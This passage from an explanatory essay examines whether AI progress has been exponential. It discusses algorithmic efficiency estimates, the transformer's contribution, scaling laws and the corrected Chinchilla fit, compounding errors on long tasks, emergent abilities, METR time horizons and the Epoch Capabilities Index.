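They collected results for over 400 models on the Penn Treebank and two sets of Wikipedia articles, and found enough detail to use about 231 of the models. Some papers report many similar models, which could make the results look more certain than they are, so the main analysis includes at most three models from each paper.

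Ho and colleagues started with a scaling law that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training data. They then treated better methods as multiplying both quantities. For example, if methods make data twice as effective over a year, a model trained on 1 billion tokens at the end of the year performs like one trained on 2 billion at the start. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the rest.

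They found that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Over five years, an 8-month halving time reduces the compute needed about 180-fold, compared with only about 7-fold for a 22-month halving time and a billionfold for a 2-month one. The researchers are skeptical of the fastest rates. Their preferred version of the formula gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a narrower interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

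The formula assumes a constant exponential rate, so it can't establish that there was one. The separate test in which only 2017 stood out doesn't establish this either, because it would have missed a modest acceleration.

From 2014 to 2023, the estimated rate adds up to a saving of about 22,000-fold. The researchers reached this figure by extending the trend; no pair of models in the data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. They warn that the figure doesn't mean a tiny model with modern methods could match a huge one. Better methods and larger training runs also tended to arrive together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an analysis by Parker Whitfill arguing that correcting for this could reduce the estimated saving by about a factor of ten.

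### The transformer's share

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution by letting the formula lower every transformer's loss by the same percentage. Their data included 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. Their best estimate was a 5.4% reduction, with a 90% interval of 3.8% to 6.9%.

This improvement would lower a model's loss from 4.00 to about 3.78, and its perplexity from 55 to 44. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so an older design would need about 9.6 times as much compute to make the same improvement (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5).

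On a logarithmic scale, a 9.6-fold saving is about 23% of the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate. In their conclusion, Ho and colleagues more cautiously give a range of 3- to 46-fold and say only that the transformer accounts for more than 10% of the total.

These estimates help explain how the transformer could have been useful while the trend stayed smooth. Published perplexities vary because researchers split text into tokens differently, give models different amounts of preceding text, and tune them more or less carefully. These differences could easily hide a drop of about 5% in loss, especially if researchers took a year or two to adopt the transformer. A test that gives models only a short context could also understate the transformer's advantage, because transformers may be better than recurrent networks at using long passages.

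To check whether progress would have continued without the transformer, Ho and colleagues considered fitting the formula only to other designs. That left about half the data, and the 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative value would mean that models were getting less efficient. We therefore can't tell from these data whether recurrent networks were about to level off, as Branwen's account might suggest.

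### An advantage that grows with compute

Ho and colleagues' formula applies the same percentage reduction to small and large transformers. Their estimate of the compute saved also changes little with scale, from 8.4-fold for a training run of 10^22 FLOP to 9.6-fold for one of 10^25. If the advantage really grows with compute, a single average will overstate how much the transformer helped at first and understate how much it helped later.

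Recurrent networks remain competitive at small scales. *Language Modeling on One GPU* describes a network by Stephen Merity that combined an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with one simple attention layer. On a text compression test, it needed 1.068 bits per character, compared with 0.99 for a transformer with twice as many parameters. The attention layer means it isn't a pure LSTM, but the small gap suggests that developers with little compute had less reason to switch to transformers.

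Gundlach and colleagues began by testing changes to small models one at a time. They varied the activation function, normalization method, position encoding, learning-rate schedule and optimizer, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of these changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings, including those from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because their benefits overlapped.

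Adding rough estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs brings the total saving at small scale to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold saving, about 290 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on the same web text.

They found that the transformer's lead over the LSTM widened as loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of about 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach about 4.4. The lead grew because the transformer improved faster with added compute. Text can't be predicted perfectly, so some loss is unavoidable, and the researchers estimated this minimum at 1.9. Each tenfold increase in compute removed about 14% of the LSTM's loss above that minimum and about 19% of a transformer's.

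Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's lead over the LSTM was about 77-fold at the compute of a typical notable model in 2017 and 352-fold at 2023 levels, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For the second figure, they assume that developers divided their compute between parameters and data according to a 2020 recipe that made models too large for the amount of text they used. Correcting the balance adds another factor of 3.7, for a combined gain of about 1,300-fold over the LSTM.

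The same curves look very different if we compare losses. This table uses the researchers' fitted curves for an LSTM and a transformer built mostly from early transformer components, at equal compute.

| Training compute | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Difference in loss | Extra compute the LSTM needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 5.26 | 4.72 | 0.54 | about 14× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 4.37 | 3.77 | 0.60 | about 62× |
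| 10^20 FLOP | 3.71 | 3.14 | 0.57 | about 280× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.23 | 2.73 | 0.51 | about 1,300× |

The transformer's lead in loss stays between 0.5 and 0.6 while its lead in compute grows almost a hundredfold, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. If compute grows exponentially, the transformer's advantage measured in compute also grows exponentially. In log perplexity, the advantage is close to a one-time improvement, after which both designs improve at similar rates. The trend in perplexity could therefore be no steeper after 2017 even if the transformer's advantage in compute was growing every year.

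Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments, whose largest runs used around 10^17 FLOP. The last row extends the curves by a factor of about 100,000, so small errors in their slopes have a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and the other improvements they studied add up to 3,360-fold at 2023 levels. When they changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, this total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate is inside that range, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

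The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few studied how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues used a network with one recurrent layer after finding that two layers did worse at every size they tried, but they couldn't tune every setting at large scales. Their models processed only 128 tokens at a time. If transformers benefit more from long passages, this limit would make the transformer's advantage look smaller.

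Earlier studies disagree on whether some designs improve faster with scale than others. Gundlach and colleagues cite several that found little difference and one, on speech, that found transformers improving faster than LSTMs. Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and these predicted the data about as well as their preferred formula. The published results are too noisy to show whether one design's advantage over another is fixed or grows with scale, so controlled experiments like Gundlach and colleagues' are more informative despite their small size.

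A growing advantage would help explain the delay in Harris and Raskin's account, since small experiments would understate the design's value. It also means that the pace of progress depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a run of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only 20-fold, while hardware following Moore's law would improve 32-fold in the same time. Developers with the largest budgets gained far more from the same inventions.

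Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute of notable models, which means that compute doubles every 5.9 months. If the transformer's lead over the LSTM also grew by 63% a year, the compute an LSTM would need to keep up would double every 4.4 months. On this measure, even a growing advantage would make 2017 a shift from one exponential rate to a faster one, not from linear to exponential progress.

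## What scaling laws say about the shape of progress

Training compute has grown exponentially since 2012, while the loss of language models has fallen gradually. Scaling laws relate the two. If such a law holds and we know how fast compute is growing, we can predict the shape of progress.

### How the loss falls as compute grows

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens of web text. When they chose the best model size for each amount of compute, the loss followed a power law:

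L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The relationship held while compute grew about a hundred-millionfold.

With this exponent, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. If compute grows fourfold a year, the loss falls by about 7% a year. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, about a million times, which is ten years of fourfold growth. Doubling only the parameters or only the data also lowers the loss by just a few percent, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

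A loss that falls by 7% every year is declining exponentially, but so slowly that a few years of it look like a straight line. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.80, 2.61, 2.44 and 2.27, so the yearly reduction would shrink from 0.20 to 0.16. Exponential growth in compute therefore produces small, fairly steady reductions in loss that get slightly smaller over time.

Better algorithms make the loss fall faster. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halves every eight months, which is equivalent to 2.8-fold growth in compute each year. Combined with fourfold growth in actual compute, this gives about 11-fold growth a year, and the loss would fall by about 11% a year instead of 7%. This calculation is rough because it combines two separate fits, but the curve keeps the same shape with the faster decline.

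The small exponent also makes changes in the pace of compute growth hard to see in the loss. If compute suddenly grew sevenfold a year instead of fourfold, the loss would fall by about 9% a year instead of 7%, a difference that noisy results could easily hide. The yearly percentage drop would keep rising only if compute grew faster than exponentially.

### A floor under the loss

The power law can't continue forever, because some loss is unavoidable. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their formulas would break down by about 10^24 FLOP, though they thought this could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-4 took about 20 times that much compute to train.

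Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor to the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters and a limited amount of training.

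Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and data at the same rate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra compute into parameters. Hoffmann's team tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that was trained with the same compute on far less text.

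The formula itself contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the published numbers fitted it poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected formula has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. If developers divide compute between parameters and data in the best way, the corrected formula gives these losses:

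| Training compute | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.55 | 0.74 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.14 | 0.32 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.88 | 0.06 |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the training runs used to fit the formula. Each row has 100 times as much compute as the one above it, which takes about 3.3 years if compute grows fourfold a year. The loss falls by 0.41, then 0.18, then 0.08, so progress in absolute terms slows sharply. But the loss above the floor shrinks by the same factor each time, halving about every 2.8 years, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

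Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful number, because even a small reduction in it could make a model noticeably better. But nobody knows exactly where the floor is. Lowering the estimate from 1.82 to 1.69 would triple the last value in the table.

The exponents are uncertain too. In the corrected formula, ten times as much compute removes about 34% of the loss above the floor, compared with only about 19% for the small transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local description of some experiments, since different conditions can give different slopes.

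### Power laws before the transformer

Scale also brought predictable returns in designs older than the transformer. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu found power laws in four fields using such designs (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They trained networks on larger and larger portions of each dataset and looked for the best model size each time, using about 50 years of GPU time.

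| Task | Type of network | Exponent | Fall in error or loss when data doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | Recurrent | 0.066 | 4% |
| Predicting characters | Recurrent | 0.094 | 6% |
| Translation | Recurrent with attention | 0.128 | 8% |
| Speech recognition | Mostly recurrent | 0.299 | 19% |
| Image recognition, one guess | Convolutional | 0.309 | 19% |
| Image recognition, five guesses | Convolutional | 0.488 | 29% |

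These exponents are for training data, so they aren't directly comparable with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute, but they imply the same shape of progress. If developers had multiplied their data by a constant factor every year, errors would have fallen by a constant percentage every year, with or without the transformer.

The paper came out in December 2017, about two years before the scaling laws that Sutskever credits with starting the age of scaling. The delay suggests that knowing about power laws wasn't enough to change how companies spent money. GPT-3 may have been more persuasive because it showed what a much larger model could do.

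Hestness and colleagues also found that better designs lowered the error without making it fall faster as data increased. Two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent for predicting words. If the transformer was like these earlier improvements, it lowered the loss once and didn't change the exponent.

The transformer may have been an exception. Kaplan and colleagues compared it with LSTMs on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs did equally well on tokens near the beginning of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Gundlach and colleagues, using much shorter passages, also found a steeper slope for the transformer. A steeper slope would make the loss fall faster, but still steadily as long as compute grows at a constant rate.

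### The price of better accuracy

People usually care more about how often a model is right than about its loss. In a 2020 version of their review, Thompson and colleagues estimated how quickly compute has to rise as accuracy improves. They treated performance as the inverse of the error rate, so halving the error doubles performance.

For ImageNet, compute rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 500 (2^9) times as much compute. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to 128 to about 15,000 times as much compute. The later estimate of 5,000 times falls within that range. According to theory, the lowest possible exponent is 4, which would mean 16 times as much compute.

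Compute appeared to rise much faster in other fields, with roughly the 50th power of performance for object detection, translation, and finding names in text. At that rate, removing a tenth of the errors takes nearly 200 times as much compute. These estimates are less reliable because few papers reported the number of operations, so Thompson and colleagues had to estimate compute from the hardware and training time.

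They also tried a formula in which compute rises exponentially with performance. The power law fitted better overall, but after reviewing more than 1,000 papers they considered both plausible. The choice matters a great deal for the 2017 claim. If compute grows fourfold a year, performance grows exponentially under the ninth-power law, doubling every four and a half years, but linearly under the other formula, as Nesov would expect.

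### How steady gains can look explosive

So far, exponential growth in compute has led to gains that are steady or slowing. Longer tasks can make the same gains look explosive. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability p^n. The length that it completes half the time is

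n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | about 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

The small improvement from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step halves the number of mistakes and so doubles the length of task a model can complete. At 99.9%, that length is ten times what it was at 99%. People often use this formula as a reason for pessimism, since even a low error rate makes failure likely on a long enough task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) instead uses it to argue that tests with short tasks can hide how much a model has improved.

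For example, suppose the length of task a model can complete half the time doubles every year, starting from a single step. Its accuracy per step must then rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98% over five years. A test of single steps would show progress slowing, with yearly gains of 21, 13, 8, 4 and 2 points, while a test of task length would show exponential growth.

The same calculation also works for the ImageNet results. If mistakes were independent, AlexNet had an even chance of sorting about 4 photographs in a row without a mistake, and the 2017 winner had an even chance of sorting about 30. The length of this streak grew exponentially before 2017, as did the number of photographs per mistake. Nobody reported results this way because nobody needed long streaks of correctly sorted photographs.

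Task length grows exponentially only if the error rate per step keeps halving at regular intervals, and scaling alone doesn't halve it very quickly. METR found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. If errors fell as fast as the loss in Kaplan and colleagues' formula, at 7% a year, the length would double every ten years. If they fell as fast as the loss above the floor in the corrected Chinchilla formula, it would double every 2.8 years, or about every 19 months with the gains from better algorithms included.

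Errors per step may not fall at the same rate as the loss on web text, so this comparison is loose. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the growth in task length came from something other than larger training runs on more text. Training models to reason or use tools could have contributed, and models may also have become better at fixing their mistakes.

### Experiments on long tasks

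Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes add up as the formula assumes. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so a model could fail only by carrying out a simple instruction incorrectly.

Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, was completing fewer than half the runs by the 15th turn. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on the first step. The researchers didn't fit a scaling law because each model family came in only three or four sizes.

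The models also became less accurate over successive turns, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. With a perfect record, accuracy on the 100th turn was somewhat lower than at the start, probably because the record was so long. Accuracy fell further as they added more wrong answers. Models seemed to imitate their own mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this.

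Reasoning models did not have this problem, and they could complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, a reasoning model built from it, managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Letting a model reason can therefore increase the length of task it can complete at least 25-fold in a single jump. A series of such jumps could look like a smooth exponential trend on a multi-year chart, even though scaling laws for loss don't predict it.

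The formula also ignores that models can correct their mistakes. A model that gets 99% of steps right and later fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes would fail as rarely as one that gets 99.9% right and can't correct itself. It would have a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, whereas without correction it would have the same chance on a 69-step task. Real agents correct some of their mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared records of failed attempts and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

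### Whether agents have a half-life

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring tasks in human working time, as METR does. Ord suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that time. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

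Exponential growth in task length has a simple explanation under this model. If the chance of failing per minute halves every seven months, the length of task an agent can complete doubles every seven months, whether we require a 50% or a 99% success rate. But an agent that completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

Ord compared his curve with METR's data by eye and found that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. But success rates seem to fall more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies. With a constant failure rate, the task length for 80% success would be about a third of the length for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, and METR reports that models' 80% lengths were generally a quarter to a sixth of their 50% lengths.

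One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord came to accept this explanation in February 2026, but shows that METR's curves can't establish it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curves. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the rest have one of 1,000 minutes. An agent would complete about 75% of 10-minute tasks and 62% of 20-minute tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 75% at 10 minutes would give only about 56% at 20 minutes. The failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task.

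Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent's chance of succeeding twice at one-hour tasks should equal its chance of succeeding once at two-hour tasks. Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence that failure rates fall within a task for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's first dataset, the rates seemed to rise.

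That result depends on several assumptions Zhao couldn't check, including that repeated attempts are independent. In METR's newer data, the evidence for rising rates disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The apparent rise could also mean that longer tasks are harder for AI than their human working times suggest.

This dispute has little effect on the shape of progress. Halving the failure rate throughout a task more than doubles the length of task an agent can complete if the rate falls during the task, and less than doubles it if the rate rises. With the type of curve that Zhao uses, regular halvings produce exponential growth in either case, and only the doubling time changes.

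### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A similar dispute concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. They argue that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, a smooth scaling law for loss is little help in predicting when a model will learn to do something useful.

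In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains their argument with a score proportional to x^n, which can seem to leap upward when x rises steadily and only a few models are tested. For example, a test might require ten-digit answers and give no credit unless every digit is right. If accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. The same calculation applies to a ten-step task in which every step must succeed.

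Schaeffer and colleagues found that many jumps disappeared when they used scores that gave partial credit. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict score. This is strong evidence that scoring can create a jump, but it doesn't show that scoring creates all of them.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some of the smoother scores measure the wrong thing. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On a test with four choices, a model that is always certain of the first choice scores 1.5 on average if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that gives every choice a 25% chance scores half that, 0.75, even though neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The score can therefore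 improve smoothly before the ability the test is meant to measure improves at all.

The same study compared models by loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain point, then began to rise. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that the researchers still saw this tipping point when they used continuous scores. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

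Researchers still disagree about how common real jumps in ability are. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, rejects the conclusion that the jumps vanish under better metrics and points to tasks such as modular arithmetic, where results still seem discontinuous. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also discusses a study by Lu and colleagues that attributes the supposedly emergent abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

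Even real jumps in ability wouldn't make progress exponential. If each ability appears at a certain loss, the pace depends on how those thresholds are spaced. Models would gain abilities at a steady rate if the thresholds were evenly spaced and loss fell steadily. If many thresholds were close together, models would gain many abilities in a short time and then fewer. Kaplan and colleagues compare the smooth fall in loss to the smooth growth of an economy, which doesn't show which technologies are behind it. Their scaling law can predict a larger model's loss, but not how many thresholds the model will cross.

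## Time horizons and capability indices since 2019

The two measures people now cite most as evidence of exponential progress or of a recent change of pace are METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of the tasks that models complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Both track what models can do more directly than loss does.

### How METR measures a time horizon

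METR measures the length of a task by timing people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They try to finish each task as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates from experts or from people who tested the task.

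An AI model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the difference in brackets is zero, so p is σ(0), which is one half. A fitting program looks for the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

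For example, a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1 would have an 80% chance of succeeding at a 15-minute task, 50% at a one-hour task, 20% at a four-hour task and 6% at a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon would be 15 minutes.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can run without help. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

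### From two seconds to twelve hours

METR's series starts with GPT-2. The first three values in this table come from METR's original tasks and the others from a larger set it introduced in January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
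| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew about 8,000-fold from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and the growth was nowhere near linear. Linear growth between those two models would have put the horizon at more than three hours when OpenAI released GPT-4, while exponential growth would have put it at about nine minutes. The measured value was 3.5 minutes. METR also compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves in 2025 and found that the exponential curve fitted much better than the other two.

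METR calculates doubling times with the same kind of straight-line fit that researchers use for training compute. In its January 2026 results, the doubling time depends heavily on the year the line starts (METR 2026). If growth had been exponential at a constant rate, the doubling time would be about the same for any starting year.

| Starting year | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger task set | Yearly growth, larger task set |
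|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

This pattern suggests that growth sped up, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had already raised the possibility that the trend accelerated in 2024. But the shortest doubling time is based on less than two years of data and relatively few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

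The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its horizon estimates fell for two versions of GPT-4 and rose for newer models. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled every 188 days on the original tasks and every 148 days on the larger set. Both figures compare the same two models, so the difference comes mostly from the tasks and from chance. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

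The longest trend also mixes the two task sets, because METR never retested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. Dror Poleg's chart of METR's results up to April 2026 gives similar doubling times, about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

### The March 2026 correction and the limits of the tasks

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program. The program had penalized large values of β, which made every curve too shallow and the horizons of strong models too long. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

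The same note includes other reasonable analyses of the data. The choice of analysis matters most for Claude Opus 4.6, because METR has few tasks that are too hard for that model.

| Change in the analysis | Effect on the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Use a different curve | Falls by up to 35% |
| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | Falls to 7.2 hours |
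| Correct for errors in the lengths of tasks | Falls by perhaps 30%, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is plausible |

The first row is odd because a model that never failed an easy task would be better, not worse. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 fails a few of them, so the fitted curve is shallower and reaches 50% at a longer task length.

The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR estimates that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Many of the tasks that appear longest are therefore probably shorter than they appear, which would make the best models look better than they are.

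These errors barely affect the long trend. A 40% reduction is about three-quarters of a doubling, or roughly three months of progress at the rate since 2023, and the series covers seven years. The errors matter much more for claims about the last few months. The horizon rose from 5.3 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in 73 days, a doubling time of about two months. Using the private-task figure of 7.2 hours for the newer model gives a doubling time of almost six months. Applying the March correction to the older model too would shorten both doubling times.

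Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes David Rein of METR, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, and in a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The series can therefore no longer show whether growth at the 50% level is speeding up or slowing down.

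In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus responded to alarm about the Mythos result by arguing that the tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success. He considers 50% a low bar because employers need software that works reliably. But METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so requiring a higher success rate shortens the time horizons without making their growth linear.

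### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Benchmarks saturate too quickly for any one of them to compare models across many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to join different benchmarks together, and the ECI uses their method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α(C − D))

The symbol σ stands for the same S-shaped function that METR uses, and the other symbols mean the following:

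- C is the capability of the model. Each model has one value of C, which applies to every benchmark.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals D scores 50%.
- α is the slope of the benchmark, which is large if all its questions are about equally hard and small if they range from easy to hard.

For example, the researchers set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a test of common sense. They estimate a C of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93%. On a hypothetical harder test with a D of 2.65 and an α of 3, the models would score 4% and 50%. The same gap in capability produces a difference of 10 points on WinoGrande and 46 on the harder test.

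Two models can be compared without being tested on the same benchmark, because other models' scores link the benchmarks. The method takes 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and finds the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that together best fit the scores. It uses no release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume any particular trend over time. The estimated capabilities of the best models still rose roughly linearly.

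The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every C and D, or doubling them all and halving every α, gives the same predicted scores. Epoch AI scaled the ECI to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, which makes one original unit about 24 points. Because the zero is arbitrary, a doubling of the ECI has no meaning.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model, which the researchers acknowledge isn't strictly true. Claude models do better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on a test that involves images.

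### Why a line on one measure is an exponential on the other

Ho, Denain and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's horizons and found that

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where the horizon is in minutes. The capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The next table compares the formula's results with METR's measurements on its original tasks.

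| Model | C | Horizon from the formula | Horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

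The researchers fitted the formula to some of the models METR tested, so the agreement is not an independent test. The largest errors are for the two Claude models, whose measured horizons are about twice as long as the formula predicts. That makes sense if Anthropic concentrates on programming, which makes up most of METR's tasks.

Because C is in the exponent, adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. An increase of 0.19 in C, or about 4.5 ECI points, doubles the horizon, whatever its starting length. If the ECI rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, and a change of pace should appear in both measures.

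### The change of pace in 2024

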